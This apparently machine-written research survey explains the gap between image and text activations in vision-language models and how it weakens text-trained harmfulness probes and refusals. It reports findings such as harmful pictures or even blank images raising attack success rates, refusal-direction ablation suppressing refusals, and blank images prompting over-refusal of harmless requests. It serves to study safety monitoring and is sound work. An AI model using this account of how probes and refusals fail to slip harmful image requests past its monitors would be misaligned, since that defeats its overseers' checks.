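# The gap between image and text activations in vision-language models, and its effect on harmfulness probes

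## Image tokens, text tokens and harmfulness probes

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-processing network to an existing language model, so most of its safety behaviour comes from the text side. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) notes that developers typically add little safety training on images. The safety behaviour learned from text carries over only partly to other kinds of input. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that models that strongly refuse harmful requests in text still carry out the same requests when they come as images or audio.

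A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that takes some of the numbers a model's layers produce while processing a request and turns them into a score for how harmful the request is. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Google DeepMind has put such probes into Gemini to catch requests for help with cyber attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. They also found that probes fail easily when inputs stop resembling the training data, in their case because the prompts were much longer than the training prompts. For a probe trained on text, an image is a more drastic change.

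One user might write, "How do I cut the padlock off my neighbour's shed without waking him?" Another might upload a photograph of a gloved hand closing bolt cutters on a shed padlock at night and ask for the steps. Their intent is the same. Safety test sets contain far worse requests, but this mild example is enough to show how the mechanism works.

### From picture to answer

D'Incà and colleagues divide a vision-language model into three parts. The vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector, a small network, converts these vectors into a form the language model can take in place of words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the user's words as one sequence. Each position in that sequence is a token, called an image token if it holds a piece of the picture and a text token if it holds a piece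 of text.

The open model LLaVA-1.5-7B has a simple version of this design, and *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives its dimensions. The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel squares, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 image tokens. A two-layer projector maps each one to a vector of 4096 numbers, the same length as the language model's word vectors. The original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, used the simpler projection H = W · Z, where W is a single trainable matrix, Z holds the encoder's vectors and H holds the image tokens.

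Newer models vary this design. InternVL3.5-14B starts from 448 × 448 pixels and merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 256 image tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL also merges blocks of four, but it takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This matters for studying activations because image information keeps entering after the bottom layer. Some models are also built to be multimodal from the start, rather than adapted from a text model by adding a vision encoder. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models and classes six as adapted and four as natively multimodal.

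The projector gives image tokens the same number of dimensions as text tokens, but the two sets still occupy different regions of the space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

In LLaVA the sequence runs in a fixed order, which *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) sets out: the developer's standing instructions, then the image tokens, then the user's text. All of them pass through the layers together, 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each layer the vector of the token at position t receives two additions:

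h(t, layer l) = h(t, layer l − 1) + attention + feed-forward

The attention term collects information from position t and earlier positions, while the feed-forward term uses only the token at position t. A token's activation is its vector at a given layer.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations of the padlock photograph's 576 image tokens do not depend on the question that follows them. They are the same whether the user asks what colour the shed is or how to do what the hand is doing. The last prompt token can draw on both the picture and the question, and the model produces the first word of its answer from it. It is a text token, but the user did not type it. Chat models wrap each message in a template, and the final position usually holds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. An image can therefore affect a probe in two ways. The activations of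 image tokens can lie far from those of text tokens, and the presence of an image can shift the activation of the last prompt token, even though that token is text with or without an image.

Which of these matters depends on which tokens the probe reads. Most probes in this literature use the last prompt token, but the basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages over every token in the prompt. An image adds 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, so adding one to a 40-token text prompt would reduce the text to about 6% of the average.

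### Direction, score, threshold and AUROC

To build the simplest probe, a researcher runs a set of harmful and harmless written prompts through the model and records one activation for each, always at the same layer and the same position. The harmfulness direction d is the difference between two averages:

d = mean activation of harmful prompts − mean activation of harmless prompts

The probe scores a new input with activation h using the dot product s = d · h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If s exceeds a threshold τ, the probe flags the input.

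Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless prompts averaged (1, 1). Then d = (2, 0). The midpoint between the two averages scores 4, which is a natural choice for τ. A new prompt at (2.5, 4) scores 5, so the probe flags it. The second number has no effect on the score. Anything that moves activations along d raises or lowers the score, whether or not it is related to harm.

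A logistic-regression probe has the same shape with weights that a fitting procedure chooses:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as a probability. The procedure chooses w and the offset b to make p agree with the labels as closely as possible. It can give little weight to numbers in the activation that vary a lot for irrelevant reasons, which a difference of averages cannot do. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, fitted one such probe per layer at the last prompt token, with 450 prompts and 3584 numbers in each activation. With so many more numbers than prompts, some set of weights will separate almost any labelling of the training prompts, so the probe can easily overfit. They penalised large weights for this reason, and scored each English prompt only with probes that had not been trained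 on it.

How many inputs a probe flags depends on τ. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) leaves τ out. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means a coin toss. Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs to compare:

| Scores | Harmful | Harmless | Pairs in the right order | AUROC | Flagged at τ = 3 |
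|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 6, 4 | 5, 2, 1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 3 harmful, 1 harmless |
| Same scores plus 5 | 12, 11, 9 | 10, 7, 6 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | all six |

Adding a constant to all the probe scores doesn't change their order, but it makes the old threshold τ wrong. An image can shift the scores of a probe trained only on text prompts in roughly this way, and a new τ would then fix the problem. When the harmful and harmless scores overlap, no τ separates them completely. How well the probe can distinguish them depends on the separation δ, the distance between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, then AUROC = Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a separation of 2 gives 0.92, and a separation of 3 gives 0.98.

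A probe's AUROC depends heavily on the choice of harmless inputs. Balani and Panda trained on English prompts and tested on translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, AUROC in Amharic was 0.977. When they were worded to resemble harmful prompts, it fell to 0.561, little better than chance, while AUROC in English fell only from 1.000 to 0.997. Balani and Panda were responding to Aziz and colleagues, who had used ordinary harmless prompts and attributed weak refusals in languages like Amharic to the threshold alone. On Balani and Panda's set with ordinary instructions, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688. Image probes can have the same problem. Li and colleagues took their harmful pictures from safety datasets and their safe ones from general photo collections, so a classifier could use differences between those sources that have nothing to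 do with harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Removing it from the activations suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

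The "refusal direction" is computed from harmfulness labels rather than from refusals. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which is the formula for d above. They used refusal only afterwards, to pick the vector with the strongest effect on refusals from many candidate layers and positions. This hardly matters for a well-behaved text model, because it refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the two labels agree. The labels differ when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

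*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's text with activations at the last prompt token, a few template tokens later. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer clustered with other harmful requests at the end of the user's text, but with requests that the model accepts at the last prompt token. The template tokens in between seem to contribute to refusal, since Llama-3-8B refused 96.0% of a set of harmful requests with them and 58.9% without them.

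In their best test, they took harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a model refuses harmful requests and agrees to harmless ones. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left "No" unchanged. That is hard to explain if the refusal direction represents a judgement of harm. They also report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction. This is weaker evidence, because the directions come from different token positions and that alone could make them differ. All three models were text-only, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

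Several of the studies on images fit something closer to refusal and then treat the result as a measure of harm. D'Incà and colleagues describe the projection onto their refusal direction as an estimate of "the model's implicit safety belief". Guo and colleagues use theirs as a one-number stand-in for how well the model tells safe from unsafe. What each direction or probe can show depends on the groups behind it:

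| Work | High-scoring group | Low-scoring group | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful prompts | harmless prompts | a template token after the user's text |
| Zhao and colleagues, harmfulness | harmful prompts | harmless prompts | last token of the user's text |
| Zhao and colleagues, refusal | refused prompts | accepted prompts | last prompt token |
| D'Incà and colleagues | harmful prompts, refused | harmless prompts, answered | last prompt token |
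| Li and colleagues | harmful prompts, refused | harmless prompts, answered | last prompt token |
| Guo and colleagues | harmful prompts, refused | harmful prompts, answered | last prompt token |
| Balani and Panda | harmful prompts | harmless prompts | last prompt token |

Guo and colleagues have the cleanest refusal direction, because both of their groups are harmful and only the model's behaviour differs. Li and colleagues label by behaviour so that their probe will not simply pick up harmful content, but they keep only refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, so their two groups still differ in content as well. They link their results to refusal in a later step, by altering individual neurons and measuring the change in the model's tendency to refuse. Balani and Panda have the reverse problem. They cite Zhao and colleagues and aim at harmfulness, but take their activations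 at the position where Zhao and colleagues found refusal.

This difference matters in practice for images. If a model detects the burglary in the padlock photograph but answers anyway, its score on a refusal direction will be low. A researcher who uses that score to measure harm will wrongly conclude that the model did not detect the burglary.

### Four kinds of input

Studies of image safety put the harm in different places, and results that sound comparable often are not. Li and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks pair harmful images with harmful questions, which leaves nobody able to say which of the two caused a refusal. They took 472 harmful intents and crossed eight image conditions (among them no image, a blank, a safe photograph, a harmful picture and rendered text) with three kinds of question, which comes to about 11,300 inputs per model. GPT-4o then labelled each answer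 as refusal or compliance. Across their ten models, refusal rates ranged as follows:

| Input | With the padlock | Refused, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text alone | the written question | 79.2–99.6% |
| Harmful text, blank image | the written question and an empty picture | 71.8–98.5% |
| Harmful image, unrelated harmless question | the photograph and "What is the capital of Peru?" | 3.5–41.6% |
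| Harmful text rendered as an image | a picture of the written question, with a neutral request for the steps | 61.7–100% |

These are refusals and say nothing directly about probes. A weak probe score would mean something different in each row.

When the input is only harmful text, a weak score comes from the probe itself: a bad layer, too few training prompts, or a direction that tracks refusal, tested on a request the model happens to answer. No image is involved, so this case is the baseline for every other comparison.

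Adding a blank image to a prompt leaves the words unchanged and gives the model no visual content to understand, so any change in a probe's score must come from the presence of an image and its effect on the activations. A blank image also changes how often models refuse. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) tested harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them as plain text and 63% with a blank canvas attached. Its refusal rate on neutral prompts stayed at 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a hosted model, so filters outside the model may contribute. The direction of the effect varies between models. On the harmful questions of Li and colleagues, a blank image raised refusals by Qwen3-VL-2B from 85.6% to 95.6% and lowered those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 90.7% to 85.2%.

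When a harmful image comes with a harmless question, a weak score may be correct. Somebody who uploads the padlock photograph and asks for the capital of Peru has asked for nothing harmful, so the score is a miss only if the label describes the picture and not the request. If the question is instead "list the steps for this activity", as in Li and colleagues' neutral condition, the request depends on the photograph and is harmful. A weak score is then a miss, either because the model did not recognize the burglary in the image or because it represented the burglary in a form that the text direction does not detect. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) builds training examples from questions that look ordinary without the image but become harmful with it, and also pairs each image with a benign question. These inputs fit none of the four types, because the label depends on the image and question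 together.

Rendered text gives the model the same words as the written question, but as an image. If the probe scores it low, the model may have failed to read the letters, or it may have read them without producing the activation that the same words produce as text. Asking the model to copy out the words would distinguish these cases. All ten models refused rendered text more often than harmful pictures under the same neutral question. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the rendered text and 57.8% of the harmful pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that decoding the letters reactivates the safety behaviour that the model learned on text. That is plausible, but the rendered question also makes the harm more explicit, because it mentions the neighbour, whereas the photograph could show a man who has lost the key to his own shed.

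## How far apart image and text tokens lie, layer by layer

The image tokens of the padlock photograph start far from the text tokens of the written question. Some studies find that image and text converge near the last layers, while others find them aligned from the start. The studies use different models and different measures.

### At the entry to the language model

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, took the most direct measurement. For each of 16 combinations of a model and a captioned-photo dataset, they drew 200 examples and took one image token and one caption token from each, before the first layer. They compared the tokens by cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles.

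| Pair of tokens | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Two image tokens | 0.325 |
| Two caption tokens | 0.101 |
| Two tokens of the same kind (mean of the rows above) | 0.21 |
| An image token and a caption token | 0.02 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image token and a caption token are hardly more similar than two random vectors, which in 4096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Image tokens from unrelated photographs are far more similar to each other, probably because they share a large component that has little to do with what any one photograph shows.

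If every token has length 1, the average cosine within a cloud equals the squared length of the cloud's centre. These averages therefore put the image centre roughly 0.57 from the origin and the caption centre 0.32, with an angle of about 84 degrees and a distance of 0.62 between them. A typical image token lies 0.82 from its own centre and a typical caption token 0.95, so the scatter within each cloud is larger than the distance between the two centres.

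Clouds like these would overlap almost completely in two dimensions, but they need not in thousands, because each token's scatter is spread over all the dimensions and little of it falls along the line joining the two centres. If the scatter were spread evenly over 4096 dimensions, the separation δ along that line would be about 40. The true figure is surely lower, because real activations scatter unevenly and the averages pool several models, but it is high enough for a linear classifier to tell image tokens from caption tokens with 99.9% accuracy on held-out examples. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 49.1%, so the classifier was not just using its thousands of weights to fit noise.

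The models use this difference. Hua and colleagues gave them a photograph with the caption of a different photograph, and asked what was in the image or the caption. Many models put special marker tokens around the image, and the prompt introduced the caption with "Caption:". When they deleted or swapped these labels in three of the best models, answers about the image stayed accurate, but accuracy on the caption fell to around chance or below. Evidently the models can distinguish image tokens without a label, but need one to tell the caption from the other text.

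In LLaVA-type models, too, the projector's outputs are nearly orthogonal to the language model's word vectors, according to earlier work cited in *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026). *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) reproduced the misalignment. This is less surprising given that the projector learns only from how well the model predicts the text that follows the image, which doesn't require image tokens to resemble words.

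### The gap in contrastive models

Researchers first described the gap in contrastive models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which have an image encoder and a text encoder but no language model to write answers. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Liang and colleagues found in 2022 that image and text vectors still occupied separate regions, and measured the gap as the difference between the regions' centres. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) recount this work in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* and argue that the gap is partly useful, because some of CLIP's features respond mainly to visual patterns and others mainly to moods that captions express.

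A gap between image and text vectors can survive contrastive training because the objective only compares the scores of image-caption pairs. If every image vector shifts by the same amount in a direction along which the captions do not differ, the vectors' lengths may be rescaled, but each image still scores highest with the same caption. How close images and texts lie therefore doesn't determine whether the model can match them, and the same is true inside a language model.

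### What the layers do to the distance

Image tokens change little from layer to layer at first. Shanbhag and colleagues ran 100 captioned pictures through PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model with 18 layers, and measured the cosine similarity between each image token's activations at adjacent layers. The similarity stayed high and nearly flat up to layer 10, then declined, reaching about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. Text tokens changed abruptly at layer 7, but image tokens did not.

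Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, found similar timing in models that they trained themselves. Text tokens changed most in the early layers and image tokens in the later ones. Their main purpose was to compare three ways of connecting an image to a language model, with the training data, vision encoder and language model held constant:

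- **In the prompt.** Image tokens join the sequence ahead of the text, as in LLaVA.
- **Through extra attention blocks.** New blocks between the language model's layers let text tokens look up information in the image.
- **Through the existing attention.** Each layer's own attention can read image vectors alongside the text.

In the last two designs, a separate projector produces the image vectors at each layer from the vision encoder's output. These vectors never join the sequence, and the language model's layers do not update them.

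Suharitdamrong and colleagues reduced the image and text activations at each layer to the three dimensions in which they vary most, and plotted them. In the design that puts image tokens in the prompt, each modality formed a narrow cone in the middle layers, meaning that its vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction. The two cones moved closer together in later layers and had merged by the final ones. In the other two designs, the image vectors stayed separate from the text vectors at every layer.

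The plots come from a model with only half a billion parameters, and they show only three dimensions of a much larger space. Two clouds that coincide in those three dimensions can still be separable in the others. A linear classifier fitted at the final layer, like the one Hua and colleagues fitted at the entry, would be a stricter test.

Even if image and text activations do merge, that might not show that the model has connected the picture with the words. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) took 13 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and replaced every image token from the projector with random noise of the same length. Accuracy on questions about the image fell by 38 to 50 percentage points. Yet four standard measures of similarity between image and text activations did not reliably distinguish the noise from the real images,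 and on three of them the noise scored slightly higher in the typical model.

One of these scores takes the 30 directions in which the image tokens at a layer vary most and the 30 in which the text tokens vary most, then reports the cosine between the best-matching pair of directions within the two sets. In deep layers this cosine approached 1 for both real images and noise. Wang and colleagues trace this to the feed-forward part of each layer, which ends in a matrix that stretches some output directions more than others. Image and text tokens pass through the same matrix, so both acquire components along the directions it stretches most, regardless of what they encode.

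Their bound makes the point with simple geometry. If the main output direction of the image tokens lies within an angle θ₁ of a favoured direction, and that of the text tokens within θ₂, then

cosine between the two ≥ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

If both angles are 20 degrees, the cosine is at least 0.77, even when the image is unrelated to the text. In all 13 models, bypassing the feed-forward parts changed the score more than bypassing attention did.

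In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the second and third best-matching pairs of directions also agreed closely when the image was real, but much less closely with noise. Images and text therefore seem to share several directions in the later layers, though a score based on the best match alone cannot show this.

The merging cones fit this account as well as they fit Suharitdamrong and colleagues' interpretation that they show convergence towards language. Image tokens in the prompt, unlike injected image vectors, pass through the language model's feed-forward parts at every layer. The scores that Wang and colleagues tested compare directions of variation, whereas the plots show position, so the noise result does not necessarily apply to the plots. Repeating the plots with noise in place of the image would show whether the cones merge without a picture.

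By the time image and text tokens merge, the model's answer may depend little on the image tokens. Shanbhag and colleagues replaced PaliGemma's image activations in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4. This shifted the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to text tokens. They conclude that image tokens barely change between those layers, but the shift would also be small if the late layers had stopped using image tokens because the text tokens had already collected the relevant information. Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding of that kind in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where image tokens stop influencing the output beyond the middle layers.

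An experiment by Hua and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained one vector to add to the image tokens and another to add to the caption tokens, so that Qwen2.5-VL-32B would describe the caption when asked about the image, and the image when asked about the caption. This worked in early and middle layers and less well in late ones. Questions that require reading text inside an image may be an exception, since Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that attention to image tokens stays high through the middle and deep layers for such questions.

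### The direction of a concept

The image tokens of a padlock can lie far from the word "padlock" and still differ from other image tokens in the same way that the word differs from other words. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested for this kind of agreement. For each word they computed a concept vector at each layer:

concept vector = activation of the word − average activation of 100 assorted words

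For images, the average activation of a plain grey picture was subtracted. Subtracting a baseline like this removes what a modality's tokens have in common, including their position, and leaves the direction in which one input differs from the rest.

Their simplest test compared 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of white noise with the concept vectors for "apple" and "orange" at every layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. Up to about layer 15, and again from about layer 22, each word's vector was closer in direction to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other fruit. In the layers between, both vectors were closer to white noise than to either fruit. In InternVL 3 8B, the words matched their photographs in the early, middle and late layers.

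Two fruits are weak evidence for a claim about a range of layers, but a second experiment covered more than 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma. An optimiser started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until the image's activation pointed as closely as possible in the direction of a word's concept vector. To discourage meaningless pixel patterns that work only on the model being optimised against, the method built the image from components at many resolutions and shifted it at random during optimisation. The researchers then asked GPT-5, which had no part in the optimisation, to name what the image showed.

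At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. At layers 15 and 20, recognition collapsed in nearly every category where it had been high, and at layers 25 and 30 it recovered only partly, to roughly 15–25% for animals, celebrations and cities. InternVL, which was tested only on animals, showed no such collapse. The gap in Gemma's middle layers appears in two experiments, but both depend on cosine similarity to the same kind of concept vector. The collapse may be specific to how Gemma's middle layers respond to that measure.

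The recognition rates are somewhat inflated because the question to GPT-5 named the category, and a random guess at the season would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Recognition failed for famous people and nationalities at almost every layer, but the optimiser may have missed images that would have worked, so the method can demonstrate agreement but cannot rule it out. None of the categories was a kind of harm, so the results do not show whether "harmful" has a shared direction as "apple" does.

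### Nearest neighbours in deeper layers

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked for the words that each image token most resembles. They ran about 3 million short picture descriptions through a language model as plain text and stored the words' activations at eight layers. For each image token, they found the five stored activations, from any layer, with the highest cosine similarity. One token from a picture of a building, for example, matched the word "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the picture.

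On average across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens passed this test. With two older methods, the rate for the same tokens was 32% (matching them against the input word vectors) and 24% (matching them against the output matrix, which turns the final activation into a prediction of the next word).

The belief that image and text tokens become similar only in late layers comes partly from older methods. One of these uses the output matrix, which fits activations near the last layer and so makes early image tokens look meaningless. With that method, fewer than a quarter of the tokens in the lower layers counted as meaningful, against 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 in models built on the language model OLMo. With LATENTLENS, the share stayed between 60% and 85% from the input onwards in almost every model the researchers trained.

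Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector in nine of the 15 models and left the language model's weights unchanged. Any resemblance between image and text tokens in these models must therefore come from the projector producing vectors like those the language model already used for text. This held even with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions.

Image tokens in early layers most resemble text tokens from deeper layers. When OLMo-7B was combined with the vision encoder SigLIP, most of the closest matches for image tokens at the language model's input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B in place of OLMo, the closest matches came from layer 16, regardless of the image token's layer. Six off-the-shelf models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, showed the same tendency. These layer numbers are approximate because text activations were stored from only eight layers.

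A word enters the language model as a vector without any context, and by layer 8 or 16 it has absorbed the sentence around it. The vision encoder has already processed the whole picture before the language model starts, which would explain why an image token resembles a word in context from the start. Measurements that compare image and text tokens at the same early layer therefore compare a processed picture with barely processed text, and may overstate how much image tokens differ from text. Krojer and colleagues did not test probes, so their results do not show whether a text-trained probe from layer 16 would work better on early image tokens than one from layer 2. They also did not test whether these resemblances affect what a model does.

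Their test is also lenient. A word counts as a match even if it names something elsewhere in the picture, and a nearest neighbour is only the closest vector in the store, which may still be distant. The method did particularly well on pictures of text. For one combination of models, the best matches for image tokens covering a written word were that same word. Similarly, some of the images that Wybitul and colleagues optimised spelled out the concept instead of depicting it, even at layer 1. From the early layers on, harmful text rendered as an image may therefore lie closer to ordinary text than a photograph of the act it describes.

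Nearest neighbours are especially easy to over-interpret where image tokens enter the language model. Shanbhag and colleagues replaced some of PaliGemma's image tokens with the closest words from the caption, and found that the model then attended more to those positions. They argue that the meaning was unchanged and that only the kind of token mattered. But in most of the models that Krojer and colleagues examined, the closest word vector at this point is a poor guide to meaning, so the swap may well have changed the content too.

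### Position, direction and neighbour in one example

These findings look contradictory because "close" means something different in each. Suppose each activation has only three numbers. The first is large for every text token, the second is large for every image token, and the third differs between padlocks and bicycles.

| Input | Activation | After subtracting its modality's average |
|---|---|---|
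| The word "padlock" | (10, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| The word "bicycle" | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Photograph of a padlock | (0, 10, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Photograph of a bicycle | (0, 10, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

Image and text activations are far apart in position, which is what Hua and colleagues measure and the cone plots show. The centres of the two modalities are 14.1 apart, while the two words are only 2 apart. A classifier separates images from text without error, and the cosine similarity between the word "padlock" and the photograph of a padlock is 0.01.

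Subtracting each modality's average, as Wybitul and colleagues do, raises the cosine between the word and its photograph to 1. The nearest-neighbour test succeeds even without this subtraction, because the photograph's cosine is 0.01 with "padlock" and −0.01 with "bicycle", and the test depends only on which is larger. A probe that learned "padlock" from words alone would also classify both photographs correctly, because the gap between the modalities has no component along the probe's direction.

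If the vectors in this example had a fourth number, and the padlock and bicycle photographs differed only in that number while the words still differed in the third, the cosine after subtraction would fall to 0. The text-trained probe could no longer tell the photographs apart, although a probe trained on photographs could do so perfectly. Gemma's middle layers may be similar. If so, moving the image tokens into the region of the text tokens would not help, because the concept would still lie along a different direction in each.

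### Where the gap narrows, by model family

Model families differ most clearly in the layer at which the image's content reaches the text tokens. Venhoff and colleagues showed models 2,500 photographs from 50 classes, each with a question about the object in it. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the object from the average activation of the question tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, the probe did poorly until the middle-to-late layers and then improved sharply. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did well at every layer. GPT-4.1 was given the class when it wrote the questions, so their wording may reveal some classes, but that cannot explain why the probe succeeds only at later layers in the LLaVA models.

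The delay can make a model worse at recalling facts about what it sees in a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 19% of factual questions about things it had recognised in pictures, while its underlying language model correctly answered 30% when given their names in text. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% in both cases. Venhoff and colleagues explain that the language model looks up facts about a named thing in its early layers, but LLaVA identifies a pictured thing only after those layers.

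| Model | Image tokens compared with text | Image content readable from question tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-MORE | Nearly orthogonal to word vectors at the entry; in LLaVA-1.5-7B over half match fitting words, averaged over layers | From the middle-to-late layers |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32B: about a third match fitting words, averaged over layers | 7B: at every layer |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: concept directions agree in early and late layers, not in 15–22 | 12B: at every layer |
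| InternVL 3 8B | Concept directions agree throughout | – |
| PaliGemma-3B | Image tokens change little up to layer 10 and more afterwards | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, image tokens in the prompt | Cones merge by the final layers | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, image injected at each layer | Apart at every layer | – |

The two LLaVA entries are compatible, because the image tokens seem to hold recognisable content from the start and that content reaches the question tokens later. The two Gemma entries are also compatible. Venhoff and colleagues trained their probe on photographs, so it could succeed at layer 18 even if words and pictures share no direction.

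The early arrival in Qwen2.5-VL is plausibly due to more training on images, since Venhoff and colleagues report that the model went through more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal training. They attribute Gemma 3's good results to its being natively multimodal, but Wybitul and colleagues describe it as a language model with an attached vision encoder that stayed frozen in training. Because the two papers classify Gemma 3 differently, and only two models are on the favourable side, the family itself may not be the cause.

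The studies do not establish the layer at which the gap closes, even within one model family, because they used different sizes of each model and different measures, and only the plots of the half-billion-parameter model follow the relative position of image and text tokens through all the layers. The size of the gap alone is also not enough to tell whether a model will answer a harmful request. The gap affects a probe at the last prompt token only through what that token takes from the image tokens.

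## How an image moves the state from which the model answers

The last prompt token takes in the image through attention, and even a blank image changes its activation.

### How attention brings the image in

An attention head gives every token up to the current one a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Suppose the image tokens together receive a share A of the weight. In the first layer the text tokens are the same with and without the image, so their weights keep the same proportions to one another and all shrink by the factor 1 − A:

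output with image = (1 − A) · output without image + A · average over image tokens

The image therefore changes the output by A · (average over image tokens − output without image). This formula ignores position, but in LLaVA-1.5 the image adds 576 positions between the developer's instructions and the end of the prompt, which changes the attention weights slightly.

A blank picture also changes the head's output. It fills as many positions as the padlock photograph, and the projector turns its empty squares into vectors too. Since every attention weight is positive, A is never exactly zero, so the output would stay the same only if the average over the image tokens happened to equal what the head already produced from the text.

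In higher layers, image information also reaches the last prompt token indirectly, through the question tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) shows this with attention knockout, a technique from Geva and colleagues that blocks attention from one group of tokens to another and measures how the prediction changes. General information about the whole picture passes into the question tokens in the lowest layers, followed by information relevant to the question. The last token then collects the combined result from the question tokens. If a user uploads the padlock photograph and writes "list the steps for this activity", the last token probably gets most of its information about the activity from the question tokens.

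### The modality shift and its first correction

The modality shift is the average displacement of the last prompt token's activation:

modality shift at layer l = mean over requests of [activation with the image − activation without it]

Averaging the shift over many requests cancels what is specific to each one and leaves the general effect of an image. The shift also depends on what the image is compared with. Deleting a photograph removes both its form and its content, while replacing it with a written caption keeps most of the content. Comparing a blank picture with no picture measures the effect of form alone. Researchers have used all three comparisons, so the shifts they report are not the same vector.

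Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, first proposed that this shift weakens refusal. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, all built on the language model Vicuna, with 1,110 harmful questions from the VLSafe dataset. Each question comes with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. They asked every question in five versions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out.

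| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.91% | 0.68% | 4.13% |
| Question and a written caption | 5.52% | 1.25% | 5.32% |
| Question and the original picture | 61.53% | 31.80% | 57.09% |
| Question and a blank picture | 56.87% | 38.51% | 52.36% |
| Question and the picture with noise added | 57.21% | 32.88% | 55.29% |

The content of these pictures hardly matters, since a blank one weakens refusals about as much as the original, and in LLaVA-1.5-13B it weakens them more. The effect was much smaller on 330 jailbreak prompts, which people had written to get around refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B carried out 12.73% of them as text alone and 23.94% with a blank picture.

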